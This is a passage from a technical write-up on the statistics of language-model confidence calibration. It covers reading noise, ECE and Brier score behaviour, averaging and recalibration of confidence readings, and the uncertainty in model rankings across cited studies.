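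This design removes linear dependency, because accuracy no longer depends on luck. Averaging confidence over many questions of equal difficulty also cancels ordinary reading noise. Yet the increase in overconfidence per unit of difficulty was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. A value near 1 means confidence barely responded to difficulty, so Claude Haiku 3's result must come mainly from its mean readings. Scale-end effects could contribute where the true probability is very low. On the hardest questions, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%.

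### Separating noise from overconfidence with a second reading

An evaluator can separate regression to the mean from miscalibrated mean readings by taking two confidence readings of each answer. The evaluator groups answers by their first reading, then compares each group's average second reading with its accuracy. Because the second reading's errors are independent of the first's, the average second reading estimates the average of the mean readings for the answers in that group.

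In the main example, answers with a first reading of 0.9 have an average second reading of 0.85. If they are right 85% of the time, noise explains the whole gap between the first reading and accuracy. If they are right only 82% of the time, noise explains 0.05 of the gap, and overconfidence in the mean readings explains the other 0.03. If they are right 90% of the time, the single reading looks calibrated, but the mean readings are underconfident by 0.05. These three results correspond to slopes of 1, 0.8 and 4/3 in the earlier table. If the second reading is a stored copy of the first, the whole gap will look like overconfidence.

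Dividing the slope for single readings by the reliability coefficient gives the slope for mean readings, for example 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. This correction needs a large sample. With 200 answers, the standard error of the 0.60 slope would be about 0.16, too large to tell whether the mean readings are calibrated or strongly overconfident. The reliability coefficient is also uncertain.

Some confident errors may be stable, meaning that the model repeats them on every run. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) measured how far models' internal activations moved under small perturbations. The movement was not clearly greater for overconfident errors than for confident correct answers. This result is consistent with stable errors, but the evidence is indirect because activations can move without changing the stated confidence. There may also be a difference that the study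 did not detect.

### Why ECE has no simple noise correction

The Brier score has a simple correction for noise because it averages squared errors one answer at a time. Replacing each square with the product of the errors from two independent readings of the same answer removes the effect of noise on average. ECE instead groups answers by their readings and takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, so noise changes both the gap and which answers are in the group.

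No fixed correction for noise can therefore be subtracted from ECE. In the earlier table, the same noise raised ECE by 0.040 when mean readings were calibrated and lowered it by 0.046 when they were underconfident. Noise can also leave ECE unchanged. If mean readings are 0.2 too high at every level, the gap for single readings in the main example is $0.2 + 0.25(c-\mu)$, which is positive unless a reading is at least 0.8 below the average. When every gap has the same sign, ECE equals the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy, which noise doesn't change. The calibration term still rises by 0.0025 in this example.

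Averaging the ECEs of many runs doesn't recover the ECE of the mean readings. In the main example, the mean readings have an ECE of zero, but each run has an expected ECE of about 0.04 or more, so the average stays at that level too. Small samples raise it further, because ECE counts chance gaps between confidence and accuracy as positive whether confidence is too high or too low. With 200 answers in ten bins of 20, even perfectly calibrated readings would have an ECE of about 0.08.

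A small shift in readings can also change ECE sharply by moving answers across a bin edge. Suppose half the answers have a confidence reading of 0.81 and are 60% correct, while the other half have a reading of 0.82 and are all correct. In one bin from 0.8 up to 0.9, average confidence is 0.815 and accuracy is 0.80, so ECE is 0.015. If every reading falls by 0.02, the first half moves to 0.79, in the bin below, while the second half moves to 0.80 and stays in the same bin. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are now 0.19 and 0.20, so ECE is 0.195, 13 times larger. The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, would change by less than 0.001.

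Models prefer round numbers, and 0.8 and 0.9 sit exactly on the edges of ten equal bins, so it matters which bin an edge value goes into. Michael and colleagues' printed formula groups a reading of 0.9 with readings from 0.81 to 0.89, but their calibration plots group it with readings from 0.91 to 0.99. The plots also give 1.0 its own bin, which keeps absolute certainty visible, but a change from 1.00 to 0.99 then always moves a reading into a different bin.

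ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, supplement binned ECE with a version that smooths the calibration curve instead of dividing it into bins. This avoids the jumps at the edges. It doesn't undo the tilt, because the smooth curve still relates accuracy to noisy single readings.

### A repeatable ECE from unrepeatable readings

An ECE that barely changes from run to run is little evidence that individual readings repeat. In Xia and colleagues' simulation, the 0-or-1 estimator would give a different reading on a rerun for one answer in three. With a million simulated answers, its ECE would still be 0.33 on both runs, typically differing by less than 0.001.

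Large samples make a score repeatable because the errors in individual readings cancel out. If the errors in the main example were independent across answers, the standard deviation of average confidence between runs would be 0.1/√200, or about 0.007, with 200 answers and about 0.0007 with 20,000. The reliability of one reading would be 0.75 in both cases.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran 15 models three times on 200 questions at temperature 1 and reported the mean and standard deviation of each score. Those standard deviations are useful for judging how much a model's overall score varies between runs. They don't show how much its confidence in a particular answer varies. The models also answered afresh on every run, so the standard deviations include changes in the answers.

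Comparisons between wordings have the same limitation. When a percentage question replaced the original request in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, average overconfidence kept the same sign in all five models and changed by less than 0.10 in four of them.

ECE can also repeat because the readings hardly differ between answers. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared stated confidence with an internal confidence signal on images of varying quality. For Qwen2-VL-2B on clean images, the two signals looked the same in a calibration plot, but the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for the internal signal. Stated confidence was nearly constant, so its ECE mostly reflected the model's accuracy and would repeat on a rerun if accuracy did. The ECE of both signals was between roughly 0.02 and 0.12 in most conditions,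 but the ECE of stated confidence rose to 0.650 on the darkest images.

An evaluator who already has several runs can check the readings by computing the reliability coefficient from the runs that gave the same answer.

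## Averaging readings and recalibrating them

An evaluator who finds single readings too noisy can average several readings of each answer and recalibrate the averages. The procedure has four steps:

1. Use the variance components to decide which facet to vary between readings.
2. Choose the number of readings, $K$, from the error that the intended use can tolerate.
3. Average the $K$ readings of each saved answer.
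4. Fit a recalibration map to the averages on one set of items, and score it on another.

### Choosing the facet and the number of readings

In the main example, using a new wording for each reading averages out both kinds of noise, whereas rerunning one wording leaves a standard error of at least √0.006, or 0.077. But if a product will always use one wording, its developers should average runs of that wording. For stated confidence, it is better to reword the request for confidence than the instruction to answer, because rewording the instruction hardly changed the readings in the tests by Xia and colleagues.

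Averaging readings across different response scales is a poor choice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* found almost no correlation between its numerical and answer-or-pass formats, so averaging them would mix two different quantities.

If each reading has an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, averaging $K = \sigma^2/s^2$ readings gives a standard error of $s$. The table uses the main example's variance of 0.010, and its last column assumes normal errors.

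| Wordings, one run each | Standard error | Noise added to Brier score | Chance that an answer with a mean reading of 0.85 averages below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.0100 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.0025 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.0010 | 6% |
| 16 | 0.025 | 0.0006 | 2% |

Four readings remove most of the noise from the Brier score, but stable decisions near a cutoff may need many more. Using fewer wordings also takes more calls. Matching the standard error of four wordings run once, which takes four calls, requires nine calls with three wordings (three runs each), and two wordings can't match it with any number of runs.

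In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how much additional runs helped for three open-weight models on 17 tasks. They averaged stated confidence over the runs that gave the most common answer. The table shows AUROC.

| Runs | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
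| 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.797 | 0.779 | 0.723 |
| 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |

Outside mathematics, five runs gave more than 90% of the improvement that eight runs did. This is roughly what a noise variance proportional to $1/K$ would produce, but some of the improvement may come from better answers, because the most common answer can change as runs accumulate. Two runs help less than they could because, when they disagree, the method picks one answer at random and the "average" contains a single reading.

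### Why a map for single readings is wrong for averages

A recalibration map replaces each confidence value with an estimate of the accuracy at that value. Platt scaling, for example, does this with an S-shaped curve that has two fitted parameters. A straight-line map is enough to show what goes wrong when the map and the readings don't match.

Averaging makes readings more reliable, which makes the calibration curve steeper. In the main example, when the mean readings are calibrated, the slope is 0.75 for single readings and 0.92 for averages over four wordings. A recalibration map fitted to single readings would convert an average of 0.90 to 0.85, although 88% of answers with that average are correct.

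| Readings | Map | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | None | 0.040 | 0.1900 |
| Single | Fitted to single readings | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Average of four | None | 0.011 | 0.1825 |
| Average of four | Fitted to single readings | 0.025 | 0.1833 |
| Average of four | Fitted to averages of four | 0 | 0.1823 |

Applying a map fitted to single readings to the averages more than doubles their ECE compared with using no map. The opposite mistake causes overconfidence, because a map fitted to averages would convert a single reading of 0.90 to 0.88, although only 85% of answers with that reading are correct. Changing the number of readings or the way they vary therefore requires a new map.

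Medical researchers face the same problem when they predict outcomes from measurements such as blood pressure. Studies often average several readings taken under standard conditions, while clinics have less time and use varying devices. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) reports simulations in which such differences between the data used to build a model and the data used to test it caused miscalibration, sometimes enough to make the model clinically useless.

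The map should be fitted and scored on separate items because it also fits chance patterns in its own data. In the main example, errors in the slope and intercept of a line fitted to 500 averages would add about 0.0007 to the expected Brier score on new items. A perfect map would lower the score by only 0.0002, so the fitted line would make the score worse on average unless it was fitted to at least about 1,900 items. Recalibration helps far more when a model is badly overconfident. If average confidence is 0.28 above accuracy, subtracting 0.28 from every reading lowers the Brier score by 0.28², or about 0.08.

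### Averages of calibrated forecasts

Calibrating the readings from each wording first and then averaging them generally gives an uncalibrated average. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, apart from trivial cases such as giving one forecast all the weight.

A comparison of variances shows why. If a forecast $p$ is calibrated, its covariance with the outcome $y$ equals its own variance. For the average $a$ of two calibrated forecasts $p_1$ and $p_2$,

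$$\text{Cov}(a,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{Var}(p_1)+\text{Var}(p_2)\right]$$

$$\text{Var}(a) = \text{Cov}(a,y) - \tfrac{1}{4}\,\mathbb{E}(p_1-p_2)^2$$

If the forecasts ever differ, their average can't be calibrated, because its variance is smaller than its covariance with the outcome. The least-squares slope of outcomes on averages is the covariance divided by the variance, so it is above 1. The average is therefore underconfident, with values too close to the mean.

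*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example in which a coin is drawn at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see one flip of it and estimate the probability that it is two-headed. A forecaster who sees heads should say 2/3, and one who sees tails should say 0. If both see heads on separate flips, the average forecast is 2/3, but the right answer is 4/5. If one sees heads and the other tails, the average is 1/3, although the coin can't be two-headed. If both see the same flip, their forecasts are identical and the average is correct. The right correction to two forecasts of 2/3 therefore depends on whether the forecasters saw the same flip, which can't be determined from the forecasts alone.

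The theorem applies to prompts in the same way. If every wording produced calibrated readings and those readings differed, their average would be underconfident. In an earlier case, single readings were calibrated because the effects of cautious mean readings and noise on the slope cancelled out. Averages over four wordings in that case have a slope of 0.0400 / 0.0325 = 1.23. But when single readings are too extreme, averaging can improve calibration by bringing the slope closer to 1, as it does in the main example.

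Research on groups of neural networks supports fitting the correction to the average. The usual correction is *temperature scaling*, which makes a network's probabilities more or less extreme (it doesn't change the randomness of sampling). When *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) calibrated each network separately, the averaged predictions were underconfident. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) calls the alternative, averaging first and then calibrating, "pool-then-calibrate". In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, averaged probabilities were too low, mainly in short-range forecasts. Temperature scaling after averaging brought their ECE within the range of the individual networks. The correction can also be applied before averaging if all the networks share one setting, chosen for its effect on the average. *On Joint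 Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) takes a similar approach.

In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) studied models that control robots. They used another language model to rephrase each instruction and averaged the confidence from all the versions, while the robot acted only on the original. This consistently lowered calibration error in simulated tasks. However, each confidence value came from the probabilities of the action the model chose for that version of the instruction, so the readings weren't all about the same action.

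### How averaging helps human forecasters

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averages of human forecasts improve accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. They applied the bias-information-noise model to geopolitical forecasts from the tournaments described earlier. For untrained people forecasting 30 days ahead, averaging lowered the expected Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but raised it by 0.02 by increasing bias and losing information, for a net improvement of about 0.05. Increasing the crowd from 5 to 75 people added only a little to the improvement.

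The extra bias was a scale-end effect that left the average too close to 0.5. Dropping the most extreme forecasts removed most of this bias. Converting the forecasts to z-scores, averaging those and converting back also removed most of it.

Averaging z-scores works less well for language models that often state 100% confidence, because the result depends on the number that replaces 1. Satopää and colleagues replaced 0 and 1 with 0.01 and 0.99. Under that rule, readings of 1, 1, 1 and 0.6 give an average of 0.96. Replacing 1 with 0.9999, as in the earlier study of the same tournaments, gives 0.998. The ordinary average, 0.90, needs no replacement, and a recalibration map can correct its pull towards the middle.

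They also tested a Bayesian method that treats some disagreement as a sign that forecasters have different information, and moves the combined forecast further from 0.5. It was the most accurate statistical method overall, but it did worse than averaging z-scores when almost all the forecasters were on the same team and their disagreement was mostly noise. Repeated readings of one saved answer resemble that team's forecasts, because the model has the same evidence each time. The human results don't show how much a language model would gain from averaging, because averaging different people also removes lasting differences between them, whereas one model's habits persist across its runs.

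### Twenty runs of each radiology case

Han and colleagues compared single and averaged stated confidence with measures of agreement, using their 20 runs of each of 94 ultrasound cases. They scored the first stated confidence against the first diagnosis, and the mean, averaged over only the runs that chose the most common diagnosis, against that diagnosis. The majority share is the proportion of runs that chose the most common diagnosis. The entropy score also reflects how the other runs were spread, and ranges from 0 when the runs are split evenly among the five options to 1 when they all agree. The combined score multiplies each option's share of the runs by its mean stated confidence and takes the highest result.

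| Score | Confidence measure | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | First stated | 0.706 | 0.532 | 0.719 | 0.597 |
| | Mean stated | 0.636 | 0.661 | 0.659 | 0.592 |
| | Majority share | 0.668 | 0.790 | 0.740 | 0.577 |
| | Entropy score | 0.671 | 0.779 | 0.755 | 0.576 |
| | Combined | 0.676 | 0.826 | 0.767 | 0.629 |
| ECE | First stated | 0.340 | 0.208 | 0.176 | 0.468 |
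| | Mean stated | 0.284 | 0.216 | 0.172 | 0.436 |
| | Majority share | 0.304 | 0.168 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| | Entropy score | 0.266 | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.377 |
| | Combined | 0.192 | 0.122 | 0.098 | 0.356 |
| Brier | First stated | 0.339 | 0.229 | 0.230 | 0.459 |
| | Mean stated | 0.317 | 0.243 | 0.235 | 0.436 |
| | Majority share | 0.321 | 0.178 | 0.219 | 0.435 |
| | Entropy score | 0.288 | 0.164 | 0.191 | 0.397 |
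| | Combined | 0.259 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.368 |

Averaging stated confidence had no consistent benefit. AUROC fell for three models and rose for Gemini 3 Pro, while the Brier score improved for two and worsened for two. These results don't contradict the rule that averaging lowers the expected Brier score for a fixed answer, because the answers being scored also changed. Claude's first diagnosis was right in 46 cases and its most common diagnosis was right in 52, so its accuracy rose by 0.064, while its ECE fell by 0.056. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 0.032 and its ECE fell by the same amount. Most of the improvement in these two models' ECE probably came from better answers.

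Han and colleagues suggest that averaging may reduce AUROC by compressing the differences between cases. Compression alone can't do that, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Voting could reduce it by removing errors that are easy to detect from the model's confidence. If a model tends to be less confident in its unusual diagnoses, voting discards those and leaves the errors that it repeats with high confidence. The drop could also be due to chance, since Claude's AUROCs of 0.706 and 0.636 have overlapping 95% intervals of 0.602 to 0.810 and 0.523 to 0.748.

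The low ECEs of the entropy and combined scores are also less impressive than they look, because all four models were overconfident and both scores tend to produce lower numbers. If 16 of 20 runs choose one diagnosis and four choose another, the majority share is 0.80 but the entropy score is 0.69. A recalibration map could lower the majority share or the mean stated confidence in the same way, but the study didn't fit one. The combined score did have the highest AUROC for three of the models, but its designers developed it on these same 94 cases, so it needs testing on others.

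About ten runs were enough for stable results. Twenty runs took GPT-5 about 29 minutes and 128,000 tokens per case, compared with 71 seconds and 6,300 tokens for one run. Running the calls in parallel would shorten the wait but use just as many tokens. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for smaller models that answer questions about medical images. Confidence from repeated sampling was better calibrated than stated confidence but required more computation.

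### What averaging leaves in place

Averaging doesn't remove errors that a model makes on every run. Meyer and colleagues compared each saved answer with three new ones. All three new answers matched the saved one for four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. If a model also states high confidence in such an answer every time, averaging more readings will measure that confidence more precisely but won't lower it.

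Saturation can remain after averaging too. If a model gives 1.0 to two answers under every wording, both average 1.0, and any recalibration map must give them the same probability. Averaging helps only if the model occasionally gives a lower number, and does so more often for wrong answers.

Finally, the score of an average describes a procedure that makes several calls. In the main example, a product that makes one call can reach a Brier score of 0.1875 with a suitable map, while recalibrated averages reach 0.1823. Developers of a single-call product should therefore fit and score the map on single readings. Averages are better suited to studying a model's typical confidence, or to a product that will make the extra calls.

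### Disagreement as a sign of error

Averaging also discards the spread of the readings, which some researchers would rather use to detect mistakes. The evidence for this comes from variation in answers. If two runs give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, and a random pick between them has at most a 50% chance of being right.

This may explain why Del and colleagues found such a large benefit from a second run. They took the equally weighted average of two signals, the share of runs that agreed on the answer and the mean stated confidence. With two runs, this average had an AUROC of 0.842 in mathematics, 0.802 in science and related subjects, and 0.749 in the humanities. All three figures are higher than those for either signal alone with eight runs. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as both signals contributed.

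Meyer and colleagues found no reliable benefit from a similar combination. It raised DeepSeek Flash's AUROC from 0.956 to 0.973 and lowered Claude Sonnet 5's from 0.937 to 0.926, but the intervals were too wide to establish either change. On those trivia questions, stated confidence already separated right from wrong answers very well, and several errors recurred in every sample. Mistakes in long chains of reasoning may vary more between runs, which would make agreement more informative. Consistent with this, Del and colleagues found the largest gains in mathematics.

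In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (2024), Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues estimated confidence from how a model's answers varied, without asking the model to state its confidence. They sampled several answers and changed the prompt in four ways, such as translating it into French and back or shuffling its sentences. A logistic regression then predicted correctness from the number of distinct meanings among the answers, how similar their wording was, and whether parts of a single answer contradicted each other. This method beat earlier ones by more than 10% on AUROC in some tests. The models tested are now old, and the regression must be trained on answers already marked right or wrong, but a version trained on one model's answers also worked for other models on the same data set.

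The spread of confidence readings for a fixed answer is a different signal, and no study appears to have tested whether it predicts errors. It could predict them only because answers rated near the middle of the scale have the most room to vary and are usually wrong more often than answers rated near the top. A useful test would compare answers with the same mean reading. For example, one answer might always get 0.9, while another gets 1.0 on three-quarters of readings and 0.6 on the rest. If answers of the second kind are wrong more often, the spread adds information beyond the average.

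Such a test needs many readings per answer, because when the average is noisy, the spread can appear informative only because it helps estimate the mean reading. Meyer and colleagues have only three readings of each saved answer and eight or nine errors per model, which is too few to settle the question.

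## Comparing models and confidence methods when readings are unstable

Noise in the readings can reverse the order of two models. Suppose single readings give model A a Brier score of 0.180 and model B a score of 0.184. Repeated readings show that noise contributes 0.002 to A's score and 0.015 to B's. The mean readings therefore score 0.178 for A and 0.169 for B, which puts B ahead.

| Independent readings averaged | Model A | Model B | Better model |
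|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1800 | 0.1840 | A, by 0.0040 |
| 2 | 0.1790 | 0.1765 | B, by 0.0025 |
| 5 | 0.1784 | 0.1720 | B, by 0.0064 |
| Endless | 0.1780 | 0.1690 | B, by 0.0090 |

Model A is better for a product that makes one call and shows the confidence number unchanged. Model B is better for a product that can make two calls, and for a researcher who wants the model whose typical confidence is closer to the truth.

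Developers who plan to recalibrate single readings need to compare the models' scores after recalibration. If both models' mean readings are calibrated and have a variance of 0.035, a suitable recalibration map lowers A's single-reading score to 0.1799 and B's to 0.1795. The models are then nearly tied, because B's readings are noisier and recalibration helps B more.

Two readings of each of 200 answers would be enough to show that B is much noisier than A, but establishing which model ranks higher takes far more data. If the difference between the models' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, a 95% interval around A's lead of 0.004 would require about 9,600 questions to exclude zero. An interval around B's lead of 0.009 would require about 1,900 questions.

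### A protocol effect that reruns can't reveal

Kim and Kang found reversals that were not caused by random noise. They compared stated confidence with token confidence for five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, which gave 20 settings of 734 to 1,155 answers each. Within each setting, they kept the answers, correctness labels and stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before each answer when calculating its token probabilities.

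The bare context was the question followed by "Answer:". They compared it with the original prompt, which had produced the answer by asking for a short best guess and the probability that it was correct. The gap between the methods is the score for stated confidence minus the score for token confidence.

| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the gap in the bare context | 0.304 | 0.145 |
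| Average change in the gap under the original prompt | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Settings where the 95% interval for the change excludes zero | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Settings where the better method changed | 8 | 8 |

The last row counts only settings where the intervals for both gaps exclude zero. Based on the estimates alone, the method with the higher AUROC changed in 13 settings.

Averaging over the settings would have hidden the effect on ECE. With signs included, the mean gap was 0.124 in the bare context and 0.126 under the original prompt, because increases in some settings cancelled decreases in others. Token confidence averaged 0.149 in the bare context and 0.732 under the original prompt. It was below accuracy in 18 settings in the bare context and above accuracy in all 20 under the original prompt, so which context had the lower ECE depended largely on the model's accuracy.

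The context also changed which answers had high token confidence. The AUROC of token confidence rose in every setting, from an average of 0.568 to 0.757, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702.

Most of the change in AUROC came from the instruction to reply with only a short guess, probably because a model given a bare question may be more likely to start with a full sentence. The probability of a short answer then partly reflects the answer's format. Whether the prompt asked for confidence mattered less. The best-scoring method still differed between two prompts that didn't ask for it, in four settings on ECE and three on AUROC.

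In eight settings, the winning method depends on whether the calculation uses the bare context or the original prompt. Rerunning the calculation can't reveal this. Because the text is fixed, a hundred reruns within one context would give nearly the same numbers and the same winner.

Averaging over the two contexts isn't a good remedy, because each gives the probability of the answer as a reply to a different text. Kim and Kang recommend scoring answers in the context where the product will use the score. For a model that checks its own answers, that is the prompt that produced them. A threshold set this way may not suit answers produced elsewhere. When a model answered each question under two prompts, token confidence under the original prompt was 0.187 higher for the answer produced there than for the other answer. In the bare context, the two answers differed by only 0.008.

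Recalibration doesn't remove the problem either. In the bare context, a recalibration map fitted under the original prompt gave a Brier score 0.124 worse than a map fitted in the bare context. Under the original prompt, a map fitted in the bare context gave a score 0.149 worse than one fitted under the original prompt.

The effect was at least as large in four models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller on multiple-choice questions, where the method with the higher AUROC never changed and the ECE gap changed by at most 0.057 in four of the five main models. The effect is therefore a bigger concern for evaluations that use short free-text answers.

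When the evaluator supplies the answer, stated confidence is also sensitive to how that answer is worded. On trivia questions, confidence in a correct answer was 0.114 higher when it was written in the data set's standard form than when it was written as the first accepted alternative. Across all the question sets, confidence was only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for another model's wrong answer to the same question.

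### Ranking 15 models from three runs

ffrench-Constant and colleagues ranked their 15 models by Brier score, averaged over three runs of 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied at 0.103, with standard deviations between runs of 0.006 and 0.012. GPT-5 Standard came next at 0.117, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367.

Three runs give a very rough estimate of how much one model's scores vary. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.006 over three runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.003 to 0.038, assuming normal errors. Pooling all 15 models gives a more stable estimate of about 0.010, although some models probably vary more than others. With the pooled estimate, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 0.0085, so run noise alone could easily produce differences of up to 0.017. Only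 four of the 14 gaps between adjacent models in the ranking are larger than that.

This threshold applies only to the same 200 questions. If the difference between two models' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, a claim about similar new questions needs a gap of about 0.028, and only two of the 14 gaps are that large. The study's conclusion that two models did better than its human tester, a single volunteer who scored 0.105, is therefore weak. The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is far too large for either kind of noise to explain.

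All three runs also used the same prompt, so they can't show whether another wording would change the order. Messing found a similar omission in the published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on computer tasks. Those intervals came from reruns of the same 89 tasks and separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When he added variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that runs the agent), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

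Two models can have equal Brier scores even when one model's confidence is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76.0%. A constant confidence equal to each model's accuracy would have scored about 0.143 for Gemini and 0.182 for Claude. Claude's confidence improved on its constant by 0.079 and Gemini's by only 0.040, but Gemini matched Claude's Brier score because it was right more often.

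According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, a model that is better at a task can get a higher AUROC because it has more information for judging its own answers, even if it uses that information no better than a weaker model does.

The treatment of refusals can also change how models rank. The benchmark gives each refusal a random answer and a confidence of 25%, for an expected squared error of 0.1875. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time and scored 0.133, while GPT-5 Mini refused 12.2% of the time and scored 0.131. Without the refusals, their scores would be about 0.120 and 0.123, and Nano would rank ahead. ffrench-Constant and colleagues have a good reason for their rule, since dropping refusals would improve the score of a model that refuses the hardest questions.

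### Intervals for the difference between two models

An interval for a comparison should cover everything that the claim generalises over. For a claim about similar questions and other wordings of the confidence request, the bootstrap works as follows:

1. Use the same questions and wordings for both models, and save each model's answers.
2. Draw questions at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set. Each time a question comes up, include all its readings from both models.
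3. Draw wordings with replacement in the same way, and apply that one draw to every question and both models.
4. Recompute both scores and subtract one from the other.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Readings of one answer have to stay together in the analysis because they share its correctness label. Treating eight readings of each of 200 answers as 1,600 separate questions could make the standard error almost three times too small. Pairing the two models' scores by question makes the comparison more precise, because a hard question usually raises both models' errors. If the models' squared errors have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.5, an unpaired comparison needs twice as many questions for the same precision.

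Each resample must also use the same draw of questions for every wording. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a simpler, nested bootstrap that resampled 53 "runners" and then cases separately within each one, although the runners shared a pool of cases. It notes that this isn't a full crossed resample. Drawing questions separately for each wording would have a similar weakness, because it would treat errors on a question that is hard under every wording as independent.

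When questions come in groups, such as several about one reading passage, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends standard errors corrected for the grouping. It cites simulations in which these were more accurate than bootstrapping.

Resampling only the questions misses any error that comes from the wording. If one wording happens to favour model A by 0.006, every question's result includes that advantage, so every resample does too, and the resamples vary around the wrong value.

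Suppose the difference between two models varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.006. The table shows what happens when an evaluator uses one wording and resamples only the questions.

| Questions | Standard error from questions alone | Standard error including wording | Share of "95%" intervals that contain the true difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0141 | 0.0154 | 93% |
| 2,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0075 | 76% |
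| 20,000 | 0.0014 | 0.0062 | 35% |

In Messing's Chatbot Arena data, 95% intervals from a single judge model and prompt contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000 matches.

With one wording, the standard error can't fall below 0.006 no matter how many questions are used, so a difference between models must be at least 0.012 to be detectable. B's lead of 0.009 is therefore too small to establish across wordings in general. Ten wordings and 3,000 questions would be enough, with a standard error of about 0.004. Benchmarks scored by a single judge model have the same kind of limit. *Ask Which, Not How Good* recovered 17 published improvements for one such benchmark, MT-Bench, and all of them were too small for it to detect.

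The bootstrap underestimates the variance due to wording when there are few wordings, by a quarter with four and by half with two. With so few, reporting the difference under each wording separately is clearer. The evaluator should choose the wordings before seeing the results. In this example, trying five wordings and publishing the most favourable one would make a model look better by about 0.007 on average, which is almost as much as B's lead.

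An evaluator with only one prompt can still publish a useful interval by limiting the claim to what was tested. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), for example, states that its intervals support conclusions only about one model configuration under its own prompts. It relies on replications with other models and framings for broader conclusions.

### Repeatability of scores and of readings

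What a repeated test shows depends on what the evaluator repeats.

| What the evaluator repeats | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| Readings of the same saved answers | Whether a given answer would get the same confidence again |
| The whole test, with the same questions and new answers | Whether the model would get the same score on this test again |
| The test with new questions | Whether the score holds for similar questions |

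Research on human metacognition often uses "test-retest reliability" for the last of these. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, examined the M-ratio, which measures how much of the available information people's confidence uses. He split each person's trials into odd and even sets, computed the ratio on each set and correlated the results across people. The correlation was 0.6 or lower with fewer than 400 trials per set, about 0.7 with 400 to 600, and 0.85 with 600 to 800. He recommends at least 400.

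These correlations show whether a person's overall score would be similar on different trials, but not whether they would give the same confidence to the same trial twice, because the two sets contain different trials. The correlations also depend on difficulty. In his simulations, 250 trials with 60% correct answers gave a correlation of only 0.2, so a small set of very hard questions is a poor basis for comparing M-ratios.

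Confidence measures can be less reliable across days than within the same period. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures, including the M-ratio and AUROC. When he split trials from the same period into odd and even ones, the correlations averaged 0.42 with 50 trials and 0.86 with 100. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts a rise only to 0.60, so 0.86 may be too high. Across days, the M-ratio had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of only 0.42, even with 400 trials.

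People's average confidence was much more stable, with an ICC above 0.86 across days. *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* found a similar ICC of 0.86 for 120 people who played a short perception game 15 times over eight weeks. A person can therefore be consistently confident or cautious while measures of how well that confidence separates right from wrong answers vary a lot. The same could be true of a language model, so stable average confidence is weak evidence that the model's AUROC or M-ratio will also be stable.

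Token confidence in saved answers can be almost perfectly repeatable, but the AUROC calculated from it can still be imprecise if there are few questions. An AUROC of 0.75 from 25 right and 25 wrong answers has a standard error of about 0.07, so another 50 questions could easily give 0.65 or 0.85.

The reliability coefficient of a score also depends on which models are compared. The means and standard deviations published by ffrench-Constant and colleagues imply that the Brier score from one run has a reliability of about 0.98 across all 15 models, but only about 0.66 among the nine best, whose scores lie between 0.103 and 0.149. A benchmark that very reliably separates good models from bad ones can therefore still be unreliable for choosing among the good ones.

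### A minimum reporting list

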